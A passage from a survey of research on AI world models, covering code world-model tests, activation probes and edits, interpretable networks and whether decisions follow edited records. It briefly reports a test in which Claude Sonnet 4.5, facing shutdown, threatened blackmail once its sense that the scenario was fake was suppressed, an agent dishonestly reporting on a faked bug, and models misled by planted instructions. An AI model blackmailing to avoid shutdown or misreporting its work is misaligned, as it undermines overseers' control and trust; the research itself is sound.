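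This limit is probably not permanent, and the paper presents the general version only as a conjecture. The GPT-5.4 models are well behind the current frontier, and other agents correct their rules through experience. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) examined 119 successful runs by language-model agents on ARC-AGI-3. The agents accepted 593 wrong conclusions about how a game worked and later corrected 451. They had no rulebook to defer to and could choose actions to test their ideas. The count excludes unsuccessful runs, in which agents may have corrected fewer mistakes.

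### Wrong beliefs about hidden facts

A transition test can also miss all errors about what the agent can see, however many games it uses. Suppose the agent can see the corridor's door only from cell 3, but the program treats the door as visible from every cell. The program may still predict every move correctly. A planner using it would be wrong about what the agent will know at each point, and replaying logged states would never reveal this error, because a list of true states does not include what the agent could see.

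Aguilar Martín demonstrated the problem with a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square. GPT-5.4 wrote one program from the full rules and another from rules that didn't mention the hidden square. Both scored 100% on transitions. The second program gave the correct view of the board in 2% of cases and the correct set of possible boards in 18%, while the first got both right every time. A log of what the players saw could have exposed the error.

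Beliefs therefore need their own test, like the one Lehrach and colleagues used for hidden cards. But a belief test that relies on random games can miss rare situations, just as a transition test can. To prove this, Aguilar Martín built a small game called Beacon. Two players each have a secret type, 0 or 1, and take eight turns each. On every turn, a player chooses between two actions, one safe and one that loses immediately. The player's type determines which is safe, so a safe move reveals that type to anyone who sees it. In the final round, each player guesses the other's type, and a player wins by being the only one to guess correctly.

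In Beacon, players who know their own type always reach the final round, but two random players reach it with probability (1/2)¹⁶, or once in 65,536 games. Aguilar Martín wrote a belief function that is correct until the final round and then returns the wrong type. It passed a test of 2,000 random games with no errors in 8,156 checks. The planner using it lost all 1,200 of its games, whereas two planners with correct beliefs always draw. The play cost is provably 0.5, and the test misses the fault with probability 0.97. Both factors of the danger law are therefore exact, and their product, the danger, is 0.485.

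Replacing just one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a trusted planner exposed the fault. The planner used the true rules and reached the final round, where the test found four errors. The faulty program chose none of the moves, so its fault could not prevent the game from reaching the states it got wrong. A depth-first search also found the fault, after examining only 17 states. Beacon suits such a search unusually well because every unsafe move ends the game. In most games, the number of positions to search would grow exponentially.

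Beacon shows that this kind of failure is possible but not how common it is, because both the game and the faulty belief function were made by hand. A single game was enough because every competent player passes through the faulty region. People testing a real agent also rarely have a planner that knows the true rules. Recordings of skilled people doing the task might be the nearest substitute.

### Tracing an event back to its rules

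Aguilar Martín knew which rule was missing, but after an ordinary failure, the tester sees only an event and has to work back to the rules that caused it. *SCRATCHWORLD* (Lin, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. The test worlds are projects in Scratch, a programming language for beginners in which people snap blocks together. Software can rerun each project exactly and record which blocks ran, so every question has a definite answer.

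In one example game, pressing the right arrow moves a basket. If the basket touches an apple, the apple disappears, the score goes up by one and the program sends a message that makes a penguin change costume. The key press changes the costume only when it brings the basket to an apple, but someone who saw only the key press and the penguin might conclude that it always does.

Lin gave seven language models 120 cases each and asked whether a certain event would happen and which chain of rules would cause it. The event happened in half of the cases, so always answering "no" would score 50%. The models scored between 50.0% and 52.5%. Across 840 answers, they predicted the event only 12 times, and 10 of those predictions were correct. No model gave a completely correct chain, and partly correct chains received no credit. The main experiments hid the program containing the rules. If this test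 did too, as seems likely, the models had to name rules that they could not read.

In a separate test of one-step predictions, Lin did compare results with and without the program. A model got credit only for naming an entry that changed and giving its new value. Otherwise, easy correct predictions would have hidden the errors, as they hid the chess tiebreak. One key press in the fruit game changes 6 of 496 entries, so a model that copies the old state is 98.8% accurate. The best score was 30.0% with the program hidden and 55.4% with it visible, while running the program gives 100%. Only 17 cases had any changes to predict, so the models' scores are rough. Still, a tester who has a code world model should run it and log which rules fire, rather than ask a language model to work this out by reading the code.

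The same advice applies when a tester changes one condition to see whether the event still happens. Rerunning the project with the change takes milliseconds. The models Lin tested either predicted effects that did not occur or missed ones that did. Kimi-K3 scored highest on the cases where the change mattered (40.4%), but it was right in only 37.0% of the cases where it did not. DeepSeek-V4-Flash recognised every case where the change did not matter but scored 19.7% on those where it did.

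Errors also become harder to trace as a model predicts further ahead. When Lin's models predicted 20 actions ahead instead of 2, their accuracy fell by 6.9 points on average over the whole state and by 14.2 points for variables that don't appear on screen. The first visible error may come long after the original mistake, as with an unrecorded key in the corridor. In the fruit game, a model that misses one caught apple may look right until the true score reaches ten and the apples speed up.

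### How well people find the faults

No study appears to have timed people looking for faults in a world model written as text or code. The closest evidence comes from game-playing agents with learned models whose predictions people can read. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) followed five developers and designers of such an agent for about four hours. The agent played a strategy game and planned by predicting troop numbers and the health of each base.

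The group examined lost games at the points just before the agent's estimated chance of winning dropped sharply. They found several predictions that the game's rules forbid, such as a damaged base regaining health. They then wrote a script to search for the same error elsewhere and found it in four of six lost games. The group could describe the fault precisely, but the transition rules were in a neural network, so there was no line of code to correct. They proposed more training instead.

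People who had not built the agent found the task much harder. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022), 65 people who had played strategy games but had never taken an AI class looked for ten faults in an agent for the same game. Five faults were in its predicted states and five in its estimates of who would win. One group followed a structured review, with set questions about what the agent did, why, and what the participant would change. That group found about 23% of the faults, and the other group found 8%. In both groups, most of the reported problems were not among the ten faults. The researchers had made some faults larger because people in pilot sessions rarely noticed them. Participants had at most 40 minutes for each of two moments in the game, so the study does not show how long it takes to find a fault.

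*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) did record times, but for a different task. Seventy people watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simulated kitchen and had to work out what had changed in the kitchen, rather than find a fault in the agent's world model. Of those who also saw pictures of what the world model had predicted, 65% answered correctly, compared with 27% of the others. Both groups took about 3.6 minutes per failure.

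Studies of other AI output also find that layout matters. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people identified the wrong step in a piece of reasoning 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph and 66.1% of the time with plain text. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people answered questions about a coding agent's run in an average of 44.0 seconds with a visual display and 99.7 seconds with the ordinary log. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), however, a redesigned view of an agent's steps made people more confident, especially when they were wrong. A timed study of explicit world models would therefore need to plant known faults and check whether people found them, because speed and confidence don't measure accuracy.

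## Reading, editing and training world states inside the network

All the methods described so far for finding faults need a world model expressed in text, code or pictures, but many capable agents never produce one. Researchers have therefore tried to read the world state from an agent's activations, to edit it and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match, and to train networks whose states are easier to read and edit.

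### Why a capable agent must contain a world model

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues proved that there must be something to find, at least under certain assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its rules stay fixed, and the agent sees the whole state. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. (The corridor fails this last condition, because the agent can never put the key back.)

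The agent receives goals made of up to n subgoals in a fixed order, or a choice between such sequences, for example "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". It must achieve each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability of success, where δ is its failure rate.

The proof uses the agent's choices between incompatible goals as a source of information. Suppose a worn latch opens on some pushes and not on others. Offer the agent two goals for the next 100 pushes, "the latch opens at most 30 times" and "the latch opens more than 30 times", and have it commit to one with its first move. A competent agent picks the likelier goal. Repeat the offer with 31, 32 and so on, and the number at which the agent switches is an estimate of how often the latch opens. The same procedure works for every transition, so an outsider can recover a complete world model without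 looking inside the network. The error is limited by the formula

|estimated P − true P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the probability of the transition. For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 when n is 10, 0.075 when n is 100 and 0.024 when n is 1,000. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 cannot be off by more than 0.07 if n is 1,000.

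The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an event happens 1% of the time, n is 100 and the failure rate is 0.1, the permitted error is 0.015, which is larger than the event's probability. The agent may therefore know nothing about the event, and the chess tiebreak showed how much a rare rule can matter. The guarantee also doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent always chooses perfectly.

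Real agents are good at some tasks and bad at others, which violates the assumption of a single failure rate. In an experiment with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, yet the average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) restates the guarantee for each transition separately. It shows that if an agent does well on goals whose best chance of success depends on a single transition, it has an accurate model of that transition. For example, a coding agent could have a reliable model of its test command and a poor one of the script that deletes old files.

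A more basic limitation for oversight is that the theorem shows the information is in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent plans with it, and the proof doesn't make it readable. The procedure also recovers how the environment really works, whereas a person debugging an agent wants to know what the agent wrongly expects. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure would recover the agent's own expectations if its choices were nearly optimal given those expectations, but that is a strong assumption to make about a misbehaving agent.

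### Reading a state with a probe and testing it with an edit

Probes look for the state in the activations instead. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. For the corridor's door, a positive score could mean "open" and a negative one "locked". The same weights provide a recipe for an edit. The smallest change that turns a score of s into −s is to replace h with

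h − 2s · w / |w|²

The rest of the network then runs as usual, and researchers check whether the agent's move changes. They need a control, such as a random change of the same size, because any large disturbance can alter behaviour. A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the network may have a second copy of the fact elsewhere, or the probe may have picked up a by-product that later layers ignore. The next section describes an experiment in a grid with a key and a door where edits of this kind failed.

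The best-known success in reading and editing a network's world state involved the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT-style network only on lists of moves. Their probes recovered the contents of each square, and when they edited the activations to flip a disc, the network's predictions of legal moves changed to fit the altered board. Linear probes had done badly, so the network seemed to encode the board in a complicated way. A year later, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a probe can fail simply because the researcher has described the state in the wrong terms. Linear probes worked when they were trained to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white.

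Ordinary text, unlike an Othello board with its 64 squares, has no fixed list of things to probe for. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2025), Feng, Russell and Steinhardt first identified names and attributes in the activations and then worked out which belonged together. They found a part of the activation space in which a person's name resembles that person's attributes more than other people's. From a text about Greg the nurse and Laura the physicist, their probes can therefore recover the statements that Greg is a nurse and that Laura is a physicist. The researchers trained the probes on simple templates, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. When the text contained instructions planted to mislead the model, the recovered statements stayed correct even though the model's answers did not. A network can therefore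 contain a correct state and still produce output that contradicts it, and a monitor could use the probes to flag the false answer.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used probes on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, running as an agent that reasons in writing before it moves. The agent navigated mazes of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells that it could see in full. The researchers recorded the model's activations just before it began to reason and just after it finished. A probe took the activations and a cell's coordinates and predicted whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Running the probe on every cell produces a map of the maze.

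A small neural network, used to probe activations from before the reasoning, got about 70% of cells right. It usually found the agent and the goal but spread each over several neighbouring cells. A linear probe got only 39% right, from which Arghal and colleagues infer that the network encodes the map non-linearly. The comparison doesn't establish this, because their linear probe added one score for the activations to another for the coordinates. Different activations could therefore raise or lower its scores equally in every cell, but could not move the agent from one cell to another. The probe would have failed even if the activations had encoded the position linearly.

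After the reasoning, accuracy on the map fell from 75% to 60%. A second decoder predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once, with these results:

| Correct moves, counting from the first | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Uniform guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40.3% | 53.9% | 25% |
| 4 | 13% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |

Uniform guessing is a weak baseline, since moves in a maze tend to continue in the same direction. Still, it helps anyone building a monitor to know that the map and the later part of the plan are easier to recover before the model reasons, while the next move is easier to recover afterwards.

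Without making any edits, Arghal and colleagues checked whether the agent's mistakes made sense on the decoded map. Depending on the size of the maze, between 42% and 74% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map. Some of these would be right by chance, because there are only four possible moves and often two are good. In every size of maze, the agent's moves also fitted the real layout slightly better than the decoded one. The opposite should hold if the agent acted on exactly the decoded map. Most likely, the probe recovers the agent's information imprecisely.

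A separate test in the same study shows that the agent isn't guided only by its knowledge of the layout. It succeeded in every run when it needed a key to open a door. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games to associate keys with goals. In the corridor, an agent like this might go for the key even with "door: open" correctly represented in its activations.

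### Edits that change how a model solves a problem

Some researchers have edited a model's representation of the actions instead of the current state. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason at length, on puzzles about stacking blocks. They also used disguised versions that keep the rules but replace the names of actions and relations with unrelated words, so that "pick up" becomes "attack" and "on top of" becomes "craves". The model solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and 35% of the same puzzles in one disguise. Across 15 disguises, its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%.

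For each disguised action word, the researchers averaged the model's activations wherever the word appeared in its reasoning, then subtracted the average for all the actions. As the reasoning went on, the resulting vector for "attack", which stood for "pick up", grew more similar to the vectors for words that meant "pick up" under other naming schemes. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. The model seemed to be working out what each action did and building a representation of it that no longer depended on the word.

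To test whether these late representations help, Kharlapenko and colleagues stored them from 40 solved puzzles and mixed them into an early stretch of the reasoning on 100 other puzzles:

new activations = ⅔ · old activations + ⅓ · stored representation

They then rescaled the result to its original size. From about the twentieth layer on, representations averaged over all the disguises helped most, followed by those from the same disguise and then random ones. In the first ten layers, even random changes raised accuracy, perhaps because they weakened the misleading everyday meanings of the words. The average gain was small, and the paper's example of a rise from 33% to 43% is a best case. Subtracting the representations instead lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones.

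These edits affect how well the model solves the puzzles, which a probe alone can't show. But the researchers copied the useful vectors from successful runs, and nobody could have written them from a description of the rule. The model also kept reasonable accuracy when a single vector replaced the representations of every action, so it must have been using other information too. Someone who wanted to tell the model that "attack" now means "put down" would do better to write that in the prompt.

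Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, summarised the activations much more coarsely. They compared the approach to describing a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of by the motion of every molecule. An encoder f compresses all the activations so far, x, into 128 numbers, which they call a macrostate. A second network T predicts the next macrostate from the current one. Both train to make this error small:

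error = | T(f(xₜ)) − f(xₜ₊₁) |

The encoder on the right is a slowly updated copy of the one on the left, which discourages the trivial solution of giving every moment the same macrostate. Like a world model, the result has a state and a transition rule, but it predicts the language model's own course of thought instead of an external world.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu grouped the macrostates of GPT-OSS-20B into 64 clusters as it solved mathematics problems, and had GPT-5.4 use examples to name each cluster after an activity, such as "known formula retrieval". They steered the model by nudging its activations so that the macrostate moved towards the centre of a chosen cluster. The model normally added the numbers from 1 to 11 one by one, but it used n(n + 1)/2 when steered towards formula retrieval.

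They then steered towards a cluster for resolving ambiguity on 33 new prompts, which produced the expected behaviour in 30. Steering with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features of which only a few are active at a time, produced it in 20, even though they had tuned that method more heavily. No edit could make the model add the numbers from 1 to 61 one at a time, because it always used the formula for a sum that long. Steering selected among methods the model already tended to use. It could also have effects that aren't obvious from the cluster's name. In one case, steering towards ambiguity resolution led the model to treat an unspecified currency as Indian rupees.

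The macrostates are also useful for early warnings. After adding some labelled examples to the training, the researchers could predict from the first 5% to 10% of a response whether a model would give in to a user's pressure to agree. But an overseer who knows that the model is "retrieving a formula" still doesn't know what the model believes the facts are.

### Swapping concepts in the J-space

Anthropic's interpretability researchers have come closer to editing facts. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces their work in plain language, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is the full paper. The researchers looked for activation patterns that make a model more likely to say a certain word, immediately or later. They call the collection of these patterns the J-space, after the Jacobian, a table of how much a slight change in each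 input to a calculation changes each output.

For each layer, the researchers calculated how small changes in that layer's activations affect the network's final activations, and averaged the result over 1,000 varied texts. This average, J, turns the activations h at any moment into a ranked list of words:

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here norm rescales the activations, W is the network's usual last step, which scores every word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging separates words the model is generally able to output from words it is about to output in one particular context. The method also takes little compute, and nobody has to decide beforehand which facts to look for.

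Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it shows up in the J-space partway through the network. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" patterns the activations contained. When they swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged, the model answered "6".

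They ran larger tests of the same kind, counting a swap as successful if the answer that fits the new concept became the model's first choice. The last three rows are for Sonnet 4.5.

| Test | Successful swaps |
| --- | --- |
| 50 questions with one unspoken step, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| The same questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | 70% each |
| One concept used for several kinds of question, such as a country's capital or language | 76 of 192 |
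| The same, with swaps of double strength | 101 of 192 |
| 90 questions, swapping only the part of each concept outside the J-space | 28% |

To test whether the "ant" pattern simply contains some of the pattern for "6", the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the unspoken step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, as it should if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up its number of legs. In a follow-up to the last row of the table, the researchers kept the rest of the network from rebuilding the concept in the J-space, and the 28% fell to 6%. Swapping only the J-space part had worked in 61% of cases, although that part made up just 10% to 15% of the variation in the representation.

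The same method can change plans and choices. When Sonnet 4.5 was about to write a line ending in "fight", swapping in "light" made it write "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme. In another test, the model had to repeat or switch an earlier choice between A and B, depending on whether the last outcome had made it happy or sad. Swapping the patterns for "repeat" and "switch" reversed its choice in both directions.

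Success depended on how strongly the original concept was present. Country names worked best and number words worst. That is a concern for world states because reviewers often need to correct quantities, such as a position or a remaining budget. The researchers don't know whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them there in a form that the patterns for number words don't capture.

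A test with Spanish passages most directly addresses whether a model's decisions depend on the state we can read. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's internal state during several tasks. The edit changed the model's answer to French when it was asked to name the language, and from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. Across eight passages, the word "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in all the tasks, including those the edit didn't affect. Finding the correct fact in the J-space therefore doesn't show whether the model will use it in its next action.

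The researchers call the unaffected tasks automatic and say they cannot predict which tasks will be automatic. Removing the ten most active patterns at each point gives a rough guide. Under the strongest version of this removal, accuracy fell to nearly zero on questions with an unspoken step but barely changed on multiple-choice questions and simple classification. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning, presumably because it could read the intermediate results from its own text. An agent with a written state may do the same, so if someone edits its activations but not the text, the agent could read the old fact back in.

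A model's world state can also include whether a situation is real, and Anthropic found that this can affect what the model does. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It never resorted to blackmail, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and related patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Reading the J-space had revealed signs that the model took the scenario to be fake, which its good behaviour alone did not show.

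### Networks trained to be easier to read

All these methods start with a trained network, but Anthropic's researchers also tried to change the contents of the J-space through training. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks and trained it to answer questions about which principles it should be considering. In later tests they didn't interrupt it, and it never wrote such reflections. Its dishonesty score still fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a test in which an agent has faked a software bug and must report its progress. Words like "honestly" and "truth" had become more active in the J-space, and removing the patterns for such words raised the score back to 0.22. Training can therefore add a readable consideration to the J-space that the model's behaviour depends on, although this one was a general principle and not a fact about the task.

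Other developers build readability into the network from the start. The company Guide Labs, in Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), describes a model with 8 billion parameters called Steerling-8B. An automatic system labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, such as "gradient descent" and "Mediterranean cuisine". Before the model predicts each word, a special module rebuilds its internal state as a sum:

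internal state = labelled concepts + concepts the model found for itself + remainder

The last step is linear, so the score of every possible word splits exactly into a contribution from each concept and one from the remainder. If "Mediterranean cuisine" added 1.5 to the score of "olive", a person can see that contribution and remove it without retraining the model. The sum shows which concepts raised a word's score, but not how the model arrived at those concepts, because the layers that activate them are still an ordinary network.

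Guide Labs reports that models with the concept module had slightly higher prediction error than models without it, and that the gap stayed about the same as training compute grew a thousandfold. On seven standard benchmarks, it reports average scores of 51.6 for Steerling-8B, 48.2 for LLaMA2 7B, which used about twice as much training compute as Steerling-8B, and 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B, which used about four times as much as Steerling-8B. All of these models are small by current standards, so it is only a forecast that the gap would stay the same in frontier models. The company also says that strengthening or suppressing a concept changes the model's behaviour, but its announcement gives no figures for how often the change is the intended one or what else it alters.

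*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) trains the network's individual units to be legible instead of adding a layer of named concepts. Each unit should be "crisp", meaning that it responds clearly to one recognisable thing in context, and few units should be active at once. Training for these properties can ruin the network. The paper reports that adding one term to the training loss, with no additional parameters, restores both legibility and quality. In the resulting model, 78% of the units in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, are crisp, as are 50% of the channels that carry information between tokens.

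Edits to this network were 184 times more local in its deep layers, where most of the editable units are. Locality matters for activation edits because changing a tangled representation of the door may also disturb what the network represents about the key. But an edit that changed nothing would be perfectly local, so we also need to know how often the edits produced the intended behaviour. The paper presents legibility as its contribution and doesn't claim that the network performs better than a conventional one.

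### From active concepts to a world state

A list of active concepts can still omit most of the information in a state, because it doesn't show which property belongs to which object. Suppose the corridor has a red door, which is locked, and a blue door, which is open. The active concepts might be "red", "blue", "locked" and "open", and they would be the same if the blue door were locked and the red one open. With three doors there are eight possible combinations of locked and open, but the list can only show whether "locked", "open" or both are active. With ten doors there are 1,024 combinations, and the list still distinguishes only three cases.

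Editing has the same problem. If "locked" and "open" are equally active, exchanging them changes nothing. Strengthening "open" might affect the blue door, the red door, both, or some unrelated use of the word. Replacing "spider" with "ant" worked cleanly partly because the question involved only one animal.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges this limit. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are connected, and the researchers think it plausible that the model organises them in ways their method misses. The method also has trouble with concepts that take more than one token to name. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate entries that a reader has to put back together. The success of propositional probes suggests that at least some of the missing connections can be found, though researchers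 have to specify the kinds of fact in advance.

A world model must also predict what an action will change. The next table applies the methods to the corridor with two doors. None of the researchers tested this example, so the middle column only illustrates the kind of result each method gives.

| Method | What it might recover | What a reviewer would still lack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the J-space | red, blue, locked, open, key | Which door is locked |
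| Labelled concepts in Steerling-8B | Mazes, locks | Nearly every fact about this corridor |
| Learned macrostates | Planning a route, then checking it | The facts the plan rests on |
| Map probe | Goal in or near cell 5 | Exact positions, and the effect of a move |
| Propositional probe | Red door: locked. Blue door: open | The effect of a move |
| Choices between goals | How likely a move right is to open the red door | Anything to edit |

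Only the last method recovers the transitions of the outside world, and it infers them from the agent's behaviour without locating them in the network. The propositional probe gives the clearest state but no rule for updating it. Unlike a code world model, none of these methods gives a person a rule to rewrite. The work on disguised blocks comes closest. An edit there changed what the model had learned about an action, but that edit had to be derived from puzzles the model had already solved.

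## Does the decision change when the representation is edited?

In the corridor, if the agent chooses its moves from its record, changing "door: locked" to "door: open" in the record should switch its first move from left to right. Intervention faithfulness is the share of such edits after which the decision changes as the edited record implies.

Unedited runs can't show whether an agent's decisions depend on its record. One agent might plan from its record, while another chooses its move from a picture of the corridor and separately writes down what it saw. As long as both see correctly, both write "door: locked" and go left, so a reviewer would find perfect agreement between records and moves in either case. If the reviewer changes the record to "door: unlocked", the first agent turns round, but the second keeps walking left because its record has no effect on its move.

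As with edits to activations, the test needs a control edit that should not change the agent's move, such as changing the colour of the walls. Ignoring an edit isn't always a mistake. If the agent's prompt still shows a locked door after the edit, walking left is the better move in the real corridor.

### Editing checklists, queries and program traces

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on 12 open models in *Breaking the Chain*. They chose four tasks in which the model writes a structured record and a fixed rule determines the decision from it, so every edit has one correct consequence.

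| Task | Record the model writes | Edit | Decision that should follow | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RiceChem | Checklist for a student's chemistry answer | Flip an item | New grade | 1,233 |
| AVeriTeC | Yes-or-no answers to questions about a claim | Flip answers | Opposite verdict | 178 |
| TabFact | Query that checks a statement against a table | Swap a column or operator | Opposite verdict | 1,252 |
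| CRUXEval | Values of variables as a short program runs | Change one value | New output | 788 |

The model first receives the input and writes the record and the decision. The researchers then edit the record and give the model the same input again, with the edited record as the start of its reply, so the model adds only the decision. In one RiceChem case, Qwen3 8B marked seven of eight items true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one of the seven to false, it gave a 6.

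Let m be the model's record, y its decision, and C the rule that computes the decision a record implies. Asterisks mark the edited record and the decision that follows it. The two main measures are

F_ID = share of cases where C(m) = y

F_Strong = share of cases where C(m) = y and C(m\*) = y\*

F_ID measures agreement between the decision and the record before any edit. F_Strong also requires the new decision to match the edited record, so the gap between the two is the share of cases where the decision matched the original record but not the edited one. A case can fail F_Strong even when the correction works. In another RiceChem case, the model gave a 6 although its checklist had only four true items, then correctly gave a 2 when it received the right checklist. The case fails F_Strong because, by the task's own rule, the first grade didn't match the first checklist.

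Each cell below gives F_ID and then F_Strong.

| Model | RiceChem | AVeriTeC | TabFact | CRUXEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.92, 0.68 | 0.84, 0.65 | 0.29, 0.21 | 0.48, 0.16 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.85, 0.75 | 0.85, 0.50 | 0.57, 0.47 | 0.66, 0.24 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83, 0.70 | 0.45, 0.10 | 0.66, 0.56 | 0.74, 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.70, 0.64 | 0.81, 0.59 | 0.47, 0.35 | 0.60, 0.43 |
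| Average of all 12 | 0.63, 0.46 | 0.70, 0.46 | 0.29, 0.22 | 0.46, 0.23 |

Somov and colleagues put the average gap at about 18 to 23 points on every task except TabFact (18 to 24 with all 12 models included). The TabFact gap is only 7 points, partly because the gap can't exceed F_ID, which was low because the models' queries and verdicts seldom agreed before the edit. Dividing average agreement after the edit by average agreement before it gives a fairer comparison. By that measure, roughly three quarters of the cases that agreed before the edit still agreed afterwards on TabFact and RiceChem, two thirds on AVeriTeC, and only half on CRUXEval.

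Some of the stronger models also had their worst results on CRUXEval. One of its programs adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so for an input of 3 the trace contains y = 4 and the output is 8. If the researchers change y to 7, the output should become 14. A model that reads code well can ignore the trace and get 8 directly from the program. In the Qwen3 family, the gap on this task was 13 points for the smallest model, 42 for the 32-billion-parameter model and 58 for the largest. On RiceChem, where the grade comes from adding up the checklist, the gap fell from 27 points for the smallest model to 10 for the 32-billion-parameter one. More capable models seem better at using a record when the task requires it, but also more able to answer without the record when it isn't needed.

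The edited trace in this example is false, and the program really does output 8. Ignoring a false entry does no harm, and Wang and colleagues counted it as robustness when their model mostly resisted an invented cost. But a reviewer wants to make true corrections, and needs the model to follow those more readily than errors. Somov and colleagues therefore tested two kinds of edit separately, introducing errors into records that were right and correcting records that were wrong. Most models followed the introduced errors more often than the corrections, especially on RiceChem and TabFact, and edits disrupted right answers more readily than they repaired wrong ones.

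The study doesn't establish why. One possible reason is that whatever misled the model the first time is still in the input and still points to the old answer. Another is that the corrections cover exactly the cases where the model got the record wrong, and these may be harder cases in which it also struggles to work out the decision.

### Instructions, tools and preference training

Somov and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was to tell the model that someone might have altered the record and that it takes priority over the original input. A stronger version told the model to treat the record as the ultimate truth. With this version, F_Strong for Qwen3 8B rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on RiceChem but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 on AVeriTeC. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell on RiceChem and rose on AVeriTeC.

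The researchers conclude that instructions help little, but their full results show substantial gains for some larger models. On AVeriTeC, the stronger wording raised Qwen3 32B's score from 0.50 to 0.76 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.59 to 0.75. The largest Qwen3 model's score fell from 0.10 to 0.01, and its accuracy fell to zero. Random guessing would get many two-way verdicts right, so the scoring software probably couldn't read the format of the model's replies. Some of the other very low scores may have the same cause.

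The second remedy was to hand the last step to a tool. The model still writes the record, but then passes it to a program that computes the grade, verdict or output. In the corridor example, the agent would pass "door: open" to a planner, which would return "right". Across the eight models tested this way, the gap fell below 3 points in most cases. Because code guarantees that the output follows from the record it receives, the test now measures only whether the model passes on the edited record instead of its original one. Some small models still failed to do this reliably, and Gemma 2 2B had a gap of 26 points on RiceChem.

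The improvement with a tool doesn't show why models did worse without one. Somov and colleagues attribute much of the original gap to the difficulty of doing the computation in text, but on CRUXEval they attribute it to models bypassing the trace. A tool does the computation for the model and also prevents it from bypassing the trace, so the improvement fits either explanation.

Tools also lowered average accuracy from 0.59 to 0.50 on AVeriTeC, from 0.49 to 0.28 on TabFact and from 0.40 to 0.30 on CRUXEval, while RiceChem hardly changed. Malformed tool calls may explain part of the drop. But a model that partly ignores its record can also reach the right answer when the record is wrong, and using a tool removes that possibility. Errors in the record then lead to errors in the agent's decisions, although a reviewer who finds one can now fix the decision by fixing the record.

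The third remedy was preference training. Using pairs of responses to edited records, the researchers trained the model to prefer the response that followed the edit over the one that kept the original answer. On RiceChem, this raised F_Strong for Qwen3 8B from 0.52 to 0.73. On CRUXEval, F_Strong rose from 0.30 to 0.37 for the same model and from 0.22 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B.

After training, Qwen3 8B's accuracy on AVeriTeC rose from 0.63 to 0.92. Its F_ID rose from 0.72 to 0.93, and its checklists nearly always matched its verdicts. An audit of unedited runs would therefore have shown a large improvement in consistency. But the verdicts followed edited checklists no more often than before, with F_Strong going from 0.31 to 0.29.

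These results come from models well behind the frontier. Somov and colleagues also switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, and every model had to give its decision immediately after the edited record. A model that could reason before deciding might use the record better, or it might detect the conflict with the input and override the edit.

### An agent that must know which files are locked

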